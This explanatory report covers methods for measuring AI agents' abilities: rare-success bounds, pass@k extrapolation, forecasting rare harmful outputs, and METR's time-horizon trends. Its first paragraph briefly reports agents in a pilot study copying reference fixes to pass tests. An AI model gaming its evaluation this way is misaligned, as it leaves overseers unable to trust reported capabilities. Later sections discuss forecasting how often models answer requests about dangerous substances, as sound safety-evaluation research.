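Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the link between the tests and the deployed agent, which the stage tests do not check. This assumption can fail if the agent learns from its attempts, as the agents in Froger and colleagues' pilot did when they found a way to copy the reference fixes.

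Prepared states can also make the bound too cautious. Agents often do worse when they continue from their own flawed work than from a correct checkpoint, so tests that start from prepared states may overstate the chance of passing a later stage. Evaluators may not know whether the mismatch raises or lowers the estimate, which makes it hard to correct by adding a fixed margin.

The method also works only if the agent fails every stage test. If it passes even one of the forty, evaluators can't certify anything under the rule used for "Implement paper". They can't fix this by dropping that stage afterward, because the error rate is guaranteed only if they choose the stages, the number of runs and the rule for certifying in advance.

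### Predicting many attempts from a few

Another approach is to measure success over a few attempts and extrapolate to many. The usual estimate of pass@k works only when k is no larger than the number of runs per task, so estimating it for larger k requires a model of how difficulty varies among tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared several such models on mathematics problems, programming problems and attempts to make models produce harmful output. They had 10,000 stored attempts at each problem, so they could predict success over up to 1,000 attempts from a small sample and check the prediction against the stored results.

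The most common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. It predicted poorly, sometimes giving success rates above 100%. The points it fits come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and the curve may straighten only at values of k larger than the sample can reach. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for how success rates vary among problems, directly to the counts of successes and failures. They also give the next attempt to whichever problem has the fewest successes so far, because easy problems add little information about pass@k at large k. Their predictions were the closest to the measured results.

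The method requires every attempt to start fresh with the same chance of success, so it doesn't apply to agents that revise their work after seeing an error. It also needs at least a few successes. If every attempt at every problem fails, the best-fitting success rate is zero, no matter how many attempts a deployed agent will make.

Models that fit the data equally well can also make different predictions. Suppose evaluators try each of many tasks once, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Every task might have a success rate of 0.1%, or the agent might always solve one task in a thousand and never solve the rest. With 1,000 attempts per task, it would solve 63% of the tasks at least once in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Evaluators can't tell which case is true by trying more tasks once each.

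Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If p is the success rate on a task, n attempts per task determine the averages across tasks of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. Success over more than n attempts usually also depends on higher powers of p, so adding tasks with n attempts each can't determine it.

The same kind of stored data shows how wide the remaining range is. For Llama-3-70B on a set of mathematics problems, perfect knowledge of the results of 16 attempts per problem would only narrow the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts to between 0.003% and 7.6%. The estimate from the stored attempts was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to between 3.1% and 3.2%. How fast it shrinks depends on the mix of problems, and evaluators with a limited number of tasks would also have sampling error.

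The beta model predicted more unsolved problems than the data supported on three of the four sets of results, and fewer on the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems. There it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, when the best estimate was about 0.2%. A single problem, solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, accounted for almost all the difference. A smooth curve fitted to many similar problems can easily miss one that is unlike the rest. In a safety test, the exception might be one unusual request that works when hundreds of others fail.

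### Looking at the highest risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, concentrate on such exceptions. They measure how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer appears in the test. They then use the most dangerous requests in a small sample to forecast the most dangerous one in a much larger sample. For a request with probability p, they calculate

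score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, for example, the highest score among 90,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts from a simpler model fitted to all the requests were too low in 72%. The researchers consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

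With only ten scores, another sample of requests can give a noticeably different line. The forecast also applies only if later requests resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals.

This method would be hard to use for long agent tasks. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, without waiting for it to appear. But an agent can complete a task through a huge number of different action sequences, and the probability of any one of them is a poor guide to their combined probability.

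Engineers have studied rare failures for decades, and Højmark and colleagues recommend adapting methods from that work. One candidate is adaptive multilevel splitting, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models. The method scores every sample by how close it came to the rare event, keeps the samples above a threshold, generates new ones from them, and repeats with a higher threshold. Multiplying the shares of samples that pass each threshold gives an estimate of the event's probability. This resembles the milestone method but doesn't require samples to follow a prescribed route. For an agent, the difficulty would be finding a score that measures progress along routes nobody has thought of.

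Importance sampling with correct weights has a similar weakness. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable when the altered sampling process seldom produces some of the routes by which the original model reaches the event, because the few samples from those routes get enormous weights. If no such samples appear, the estimate omits those routes and comes out too low, even though the altered process may produce the event very often. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as still in its infancy for language models.

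### Errors that matter when ruling out a danger

Overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad in an ordinary benchmark, but underestimates are worse when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability. An overestimate may cause an unnecessary delay, while an underestimate may lead a developer to release an agent that can do harm. The milestone method usually underestimates, because it leaves out unexpected routes. A high milestone estimate is therefore a good reason for concern, but a low one is weak reassurance unless the task really has only one route.

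When successes are rare, a wrongly rejected run is harder to catch than a wrongly accepted one. Evaluators will probably check the only success in a thousand runs closely enough to notice a mistake, but a wrongly rejected run is hard to spot among the other failures. If a grader misses half of all successes, the true upper bound on the success rate after forty recorded failures is about 14%, not 7%.

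A poor harness can also hide a model's ability. More runs of the setup that first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a low score on CORE-Bench would only have narrowed the margin of error around a misleading number. Likewise, a result of zero successes applies only to the agent tested, with its particular tools, instructions and budget.

Even a correct upper bound on the success rate may not be low enough to make success unlikely over many runs. An agent that succeeds in an average of one complete run out of 2,700 has a 97.5% chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent runs. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate would have to be about one in a million. Establishing such a low rate from full runs alone would take about three million consecutive failures. For long tasks, any such claim therefore has to rely on assumptions about the stages, and evaluators need to test those assumptions as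 seriously as they test the agent.

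## How is the difficulty of a task measured?

A success rate means little unless evaluators know how hard the tasks were. An agent that solves 20% of one benchmark may be more capable than an agent that solves 60% of another. Designers often pick tasks that current models fail, so a low score can reflect the choice of tasks as much as the agent's ability. With a common scale of difficulty, evaluators can compare agents tested on different benchmarks, including agents released years apart.

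### Four scales of difficulty

| Scale | Where the number comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | Skilled people do the task against the clock | Long tasks are expensive to time, and the result depends on who does them |
| Human success rate | Evaluators count how many people can do the task | Rare knowledge can make a short task look hard |
| Expert rating | An expert judges the task without doing it | A bad guess may go unnoticed |
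| Agents' results | A statistical model infers difficulty from which agents succeed | The unit has no meaning outside the model |

In the AXRP interview, Rein said that researchers usually showed progress with questions that fewer and fewer people could answer. By 2025, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but still struggled with everyday errands slightly harder than booking a flight. METR instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes people who already know the field. Times from people picked at random would be less useful, because those people would never do such work.

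Human success rates can still supplement working time as a measure of difficulty. In METR's first study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. If skilled people completed 40% of eight-hour tasks, an agent that completed 45% would be ahead of them, although its 50% horizon would be under eight hours. METR has given these human rates little weight because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That is a serious problem for the proposal, since people who quit because the pay isn't worth it lower the human success rate, which makes the agent look better without showing that the task is hard.

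OpenAI found no correlation between what freelance software jobs paid and how often a model completed them, so a job's price may not be a good substitute for working time as a measure of difficulty. METR has not been able to explain this result.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method with 170 tasks. The easiest include picking out a script from four file names, which takes 3 seconds. In one of the hardest, which takes 8 hours, the agent has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The method has four steps:

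1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's participants had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.
2. For each task, the evaluators take the geometric mean of the successful times. This is the task's human time, t.
3. Each agent attempts every task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the evaluators set the pass mark at a human level of performance.
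4. The evaluators fit a curve to each agent's results and read the time horizon from it.

The curve is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

P(t) is the agent's predicted success rate on tasks with human time t, and h is its 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the human time doubles the odds of failure. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

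horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Some tasks are close variants of one another, so each task in a group of n variants counts 1/√n as much as a task with no variants.

### A worked example

Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up after 6. The geometric mean of the successful times, which leaves out the fourth person's attempt, is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. The ordinary average of those times is higher, at 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest time has more influence on it. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would raise its human times by about 25%.

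Suppose an agent attempts the same number of tasks at each of three lengths. The last column shows what happens if a new version improves only on the longest tasks.

| | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Fitted slope β | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 50% time horizon | 2 hours | 3 hours 14 minutes |
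| 80% time horizon | 30 minutes | 21 minutes |

The first version's results lie exactly on a curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1. The new version does at least as well at every task length, but its 80% horizon is shorter. Its better results on long tasks make the best-fitting curve flatter, and that curve passes below 80% at 30 minutes.

Improvement on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon. When METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The original curve was unusually flat because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks. Giving all agents' curves the same slope reduces this problem and predicted results on unseen task families better than the other curves METR tried.

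### Whose working time?

People differ greatly in how long they take to complete the same task. METR estimates that 80% of single successful attempts take within about a factor of 3 of the task's true human time. If the errors are independent, averaging four successful attempts would narrow this range to a factor of about 1.6.

The people METR hires can take longer than the people who normally do the work, and timing more attempts doesn't correct for this. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some tasks from METR's own software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. Agents' success rates were close to those predicted from the contractors' times and lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times, which makes sense because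 the agents also started without knowing the code.

Expert ratings have the same ambiguity. The time ratings for SWE-bench Verified were meant to estimate how long a developer familiar with the project would need, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the ratings underestimate contractors' times on the easier tasks. A time rating is hard to interpret unless the raters specify how much the worker already knows.

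### Failed attempts and uncertain times

METR treats each human time as exact when it fits its curve. It leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But a failure after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. In the example above, counting the fourth person as needing at least 6 hours would raise the geometric mean from 2 hours to at least 2 hours 38 minutes. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died, can handle such incomplete times. Rein said METR would need more attempts per task to use it effectively.

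In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include these uncertainties:

- Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the time horizons by 28% to 47%.
- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.
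- The doubling time, which is how long it takes the leading agents' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on ratios between horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratios stay the same. If one agent has a measured horizon of 2 hours and a later agent has one of 4 hours, their true horizons might be 3 and 6 hours, but the horizon has still doubled.

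An error in the measured human times that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one such possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The measured times would then be too short for the hardest tasks, and the agents' true horizons would have grown faster than the measured ones. For example, if tasks measured at one hour really take one hour, but tasks measured at four hours really take eight, then a measured rise from one hour to four is really a rise from one to eight, which is three doublings in the same period instead of two.

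### Tasks nobody has finished

If nobody has completed a task, METR has no successful times to average. It then uses an estimate, usually from a researcher who may consult an expert, or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Rein believed METR had only an estimate, and no human attempt, for the task of finding two matching inputs for the modified MD5 algorithm.

Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take 8 hours or more. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of those 31 have measured human times. The number of tasks this long more than doubled from 14 in the previous version, but the number with measured times fell from 6 to 5.

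To check the estimates, METR compared them with the time people later took to complete the same tasks. It concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true time. The estimates may be less accurate for tasks nobody has finished, because the check could only include completed tasks.

Random errors in time estimates also make the longest tasks look longer than they are. There are more 8-hour tasks than 30-hour tasks, so a task estimated at 16 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 8-hour task than an underestimated 30-hour one. METR therefore thinks most of its longest times are too high, which makes the best agents' 50% horizons too long. One correction for this noise would cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Ignoring failed human attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured both biases well enough to know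 which is larger.

With so few long tasks, a handful of them can determine the result. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model did very well on five of those tasks, all in machine learning. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95% interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

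Measuring more long tasks would take a lot of skilled work. Suppose evaluators want to time three successful attempts at a task that takes a 40-hour working week. If half of all attempts succeed, as in METR's longer tasks, they would need about six attempts. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the six attempts would take 240 hours for one task. Thirty such tasks would take 7,200 hours, almost three times the total for METR's first study.

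One alternative is to fix the time and measure how much people achieve. METR includes the machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench in its suite and counts them all as eight-hour tasks. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. This method doesn't require anyone to finish the task, but it only works for tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster.

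METR's latest tests depend even more on estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented an update with new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks' estimated human times are far longer than those in the original suite. A critic of METR's method, writing on the news site Transformer, objects that many horizons in other fields rely on annotators' guesses instead of timed attempts. Because those guesses may share the same errors, agreement between such horizons is weaker evidence than it seems.

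### Inferring difficulty from agents' results

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can estimate difficulty without timing anyone. Test designers use it to compare students who answered different questions. They estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, based on which questions each student answered correctly. Evaluators can do the same with agents and tasks.

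In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability a minus the task's difficulty d:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%. Turning the formula around gives the gap from a measured success rate:

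a − d = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Suppose agent F builds the library's search page in 80% of its attempts and the reservations system in 50%. The formula gives gaps of 1.39 and 0, so reservations are 1.39 units harder than the search page. If a weaker agent, G, builds the search page in 50% of its attempts, the model predicts 20% success on reservations. Real results don't fit the model perfectly, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the full set of results most likely.

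The prediction for agent G relies on the assumption that the two tasks differ in difficulty by the same amount for every agent. If agent G were better at reservations than at the search page, a single difficulty number per task could not describe both agents.

The scale also has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. If every agent fails a task every time, evaluators can only conclude that the task is harder than the ones some agents solved. Raising the task's estimated difficulty always improves the model's fit, so the best estimate is infinite unless the evaluators add an assumption about how difficulties vary. Agents' results therefore provide little information about the difficulty of the hardest tasks, for which human times are also scarce.

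METR's curve is closely related to the Rasch model. If the slope is the same for every agent, the curve is a Rasch model that uses the logarithm of human time as each task's difficulty instead of inferring the difficulty from agents' results.

### Where human time and difficulty part ways

METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by reanalyzing METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They modeled each task's difficulty as the sum of three parts: a smooth curve that depends on human time, an effect shared by similar tasks, and an effect specific to the task. Agents' results determined the shape of the curve.

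Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose an agent solves 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, and that its success rate falls evenly between them on a logarithmic time scale. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes. If its success rate rises by two percentage points at every length, its horizon almost quadruples to 30 minutes, even though the agent has hardly changed.

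Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical model by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. It did better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the two methods gave almost the same predictions. The flat stretch therefore matters more for interpreting past progress than for scoring current agents. It may also be specific to the tasks METR selected.

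The reanalysis also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its hours and minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart, but they warn that difficulty may rise faster or slower with human time beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks.

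Tasks that take humans the same time also vary widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that allowing for harder and easier tasks would make 80% horizons about a tenth as long. Most of the other curves METR tested gave longer 80% horizons instead, up to twice as long for recent models. METR's curve already includes hard and easy tasks in its average, so Moss's description seems too strong. But such different results from the same data suggest that 80% horizons depend heavily on the statistical model.

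The time a task takes people is a better guide to its difficulty in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks overall, but they cite earlier work by METR in which it predicted success poorly on questions about videos. In a field where human time is a poor predictor, a time horizon means little, even if evaluators time people accurately.

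### Adding up the stages

If evaluators could calculate a sequence's difficulty from its stages, they wouldn't need to pay people to work for days. If each of the library's twelve tasks took a skilled person 30 minutes, the whole system would seem to take six hours.

But the sum of the times can be too high, because it ignores what people learn from earlier tasks. If a different person does each task, everyone has to read the existing code first. If that reading takes 20 of the 30 minutes, one person who built the whole system would read the code only once and finish in about 2 hours 20 minutes. The sum could also be too low, because separate timings start from correct code and leave out the time people spend finding and fixing their own earlier mistakes.

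Even if the human times add up correctly, METR's curve gives a success rate for the whole sequence that doesn't match the rate calculated from its stages. In the worked example, the first version of the agent succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks. If the twelve 30-minute stages are independent, it completes all of them in 0.8¹², or 7%, of runs, but the curve predicts 25% for a six-hour task. The half-life model would give 7% by either calculation.

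Existing data may not show which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both types of curve to results on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two types ranked the models almost identically and gave similar horizons. The choice of curve hardly matters for comparing agents, but it can change the predicted success rate for a long sequence severalfold.

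Under item response theory, the difficulty of a sequence isn't simply the sum of its stages' difficulties either. The table gives an example with two independent stages, each with difficulty 0, where a run succeeds only if the agent passes both. It shows how difficult the pair would appear for three agents.

| Agent's ability | Success on each stage | Success on both | Apparent difficulty of the pair |
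|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 78% | 0.8 |

The pair seems harder for the weak agent than for the strong one, so no single difficulty rating fits both agents. Evaluators have to predict success separately for each agent.

Zhao points out that any such prediction assumes that agent tasks begin with comparable work even when they take people different amounts of time, and nobody yet knows whether they do. The first half hour of a six-hour project may involve choosing a design that has to support everything after it, while a half-hour task may need no design at all. Evaluators could begin to test this on sequences of three or four stages, which are short enough that people can complete the stages both separately and in one continuous attempt.

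## What does each design show about progress over time?

If evaluators measure each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, they can put agents released years apart on the same chart. Most of the evidence about long-run progress comes from such charts, based on standalone tasks. Most sequence benchmarks for language-model agents date from 2026, so they have little history. But simple arithmetic shows that the same improvement can look steady on one kind of test and sudden on the other.

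### METR's trend and its changing tasks

METR's first study, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the leading agents' 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. According to METR, steady doubling fitted the original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

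In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The new suite gave a different recent trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, old → new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold → 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold → 6.9-fold |
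| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold → 17-fold |

The models were largely the same. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line through them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It also switched the software it uses to run the tasks, but this had little effect. The figure for the whole period stayed the same, but it relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

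### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when its tasks are too easy to tell the best agents apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that the same problem exists at the bottom of the scale, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%.

METR's suite was close to saturation by February 2026, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate that horizon, evaluators need tasks that the agent fails about half the time or more. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Such results set a fairly firm lower limit on the horizon but a very loose upper one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the interval covers about 13 months of progress.

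On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

METR then relied more on other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A speed contest has no score of 100%, so it saturates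 less easily. But one task is much weaker evidence of general progress than 228 tasks, and the developer's information is not an independent measurement.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on a new set of tasks, many far longer than the old ones and some open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with the earlier chart, since two doublings at that rate from 12 hours in February give 48 hours by mid-September.

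A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than version 1.1's figure for models since 2023 and longer than its figure for models since 2024. The update is therefore good evidence that exponential growth continued, but it doesn't show that growth sped up again.

The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. The doubling time held up well in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but errors limited to the longest tasks could still change it, because the newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, a 40-hour horizon would be 20 hours, and the newest models would be one doubling, or 3.6 months, behind where the chart shows them.

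The result also gives a rough check on two forecasts by Cotra, though they were for tasks like those in the old suite. In January 2026, she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. A 40-hour work week is at the top of her first range and well below her second guess.

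Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, so a model can apparently clear the bar without producing a useful design. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5.

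Mythos 5 had shown a related weakness in June. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize.

There are too few judgment tasks to calculate a doubling time, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows the direction of progress but not its rate. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Progress on them may also be slower, because developers can most easily train models with reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Time horizons are measured on the same kind of task, so their growth may not extend to work that a program cannot grade.

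### When a long task is already a sequence

Cotra doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning for tasks that take several weeks, because longer tasks are easier to divide among people. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split, although its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually benefits from a design document and from being divided into parts that different people can work on at the same time.

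If all very long projects could be divided cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some planning and assigning the work and others carrying out the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. She mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, since adding people speeds up only the work that can be divided.

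Her argument also implies that progress from a one-hour horizon to eight hours mostly reflects better handling of a single connected problem, while progress from one month to eight months may depend more on planning, keeping records and building on earlier work. Standalone tests of the parts would not measure those abilities, so evaluators would need task sequences.

### One improvement, four trends

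Under the pⁿ model, an agent completes a chain of 20 equally hard stages with probability p²⁰. If one failure ends the run, the average number of stages completed before it is

average = p + p² + … + p²⁰ = p × (1 − p²⁰) ÷ (1 − p)

| Success per stage | All 20 stages completed | Average stages before the first failure | Chain length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4.0 | 3 |
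| 90% | 12% | 7.9 | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 18.0 | 69 |

Suppose three models released a year apart have success rates of 80%, 90% and 95% per stage, so each halves the previous model's error rate. Progress seems to slow when evaluators test stages separately, since the gain falls from 10 percentage points to 5, but it seems to speed up when they count completed chains, since the gain rises from 11 points to 24. The average number of stages completed grows by about four each year, and the length of chain that the agent completes half the time doubles.

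If the error rate keeps halving, full completion rises to 60%, 78% and then 88%. The yearly gains shrink again, so a chart of completed chains is S-shaped. Someone who saw only that chart might infer a breakthrough in the middle and a plateau at the end, although the error rate fell at the same pace throughout.

Results on the CALVIN robot test go back far enough to show how much measured progress depends on the choice of score. Between 2021 and 2026, the best models' rate of completing all five instructions rose more than a thousandfold, while the average number they completed in a row rose about sevenfold.

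### Sudden jumps and plateaus

Researchers had this argument about language models before they had it about agents. In 2022, several groups reported that some abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when only a completely correct answer counted. When the researchers counted how many symbols were wrong, the same models' scores improved smoothly with size. An answer with several digits is like a short task sequence, because every digit has to be right.

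An agent can improve even while its completion rate on long task sequences appears flat. If its success rate per stage rises from 60% to 80%, it still completes only about 1% of 20-stage chains, so a hundred runs might not reveal any progress. But the average number of stages it completes before failing would rise from 1.5 to 4.0.

But a smooth score can also hide a real jump. Suppose an agent never passes the sixth of 20 stages but passes each of the others 99% of the time. Its average success rate per stage is 94%, though it never finishes the full sequence. If a new model passes the sixth stage as reliably as the others, the average rises only to 99%, while full completion rises from 0% to 82%, a major improvement for anyone who needs the finished work. Evaluators can check each stage's success rate to see whether a jump in full completion comes from multiplying small improvements across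 many stages or, as here, from a large improvement in one.

Changes in the long-run trend need a different test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and compared how well each curve predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best fit used separate straight lines for models that reason before answering and models that don't. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

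The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because the best score rises in small, frequent steps. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in intermediate scores for the days between releases, and its main conclusions held. The evidence for acceleration is therefore fairly strong in mathematics and programming, which dominate the three measures.

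### Making a saturated test harder

A designer can make a saturated set of standalone tasks harder only by finding harder tasks. They can make a sequence harder with less effort by adding more stages of the same difficulty. Agents that pass 98% and 99% of separate stages are hard to tell apart, but on a sequence of 69 such stages they would succeed 25% and 50% of the time.

The wider gap doesn't provide more evidence by itself. With 6,900 attempts per agent at separate stages, the one-point difference would be almost five times its standard error. With 100 chains of 69 stages, which take no more attempts, the 25-point difference would be about four times its standard error. Longer chains are worthwhile when they test something new, such as whether an agent can build on its own work. Chains that only repeat easy stages measure how reliably an agent does easy work, but not whether it could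 do anything harder.

Scores on harder tasks also can't be compared directly with earlier scores, a problem METR's second suite created for the trend since 2023. Researchers usually address this by running older models on the new tasks. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models in its original data. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the harness. Ho and colleagues use a statistical model to connect different benchmarks. This lets researchers compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but only if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

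Adding stages to the end of a sequence keeps results for the original stages roughly comparable with earlier results, provided the agent has the same budget for those stages. The extra work may still affect how the agent does the early stages, as it did in Zhao's arithmetic chains. Adding a stage near the beginning is more disruptive, because every later stage then starts from a different state.

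### Larger budgets

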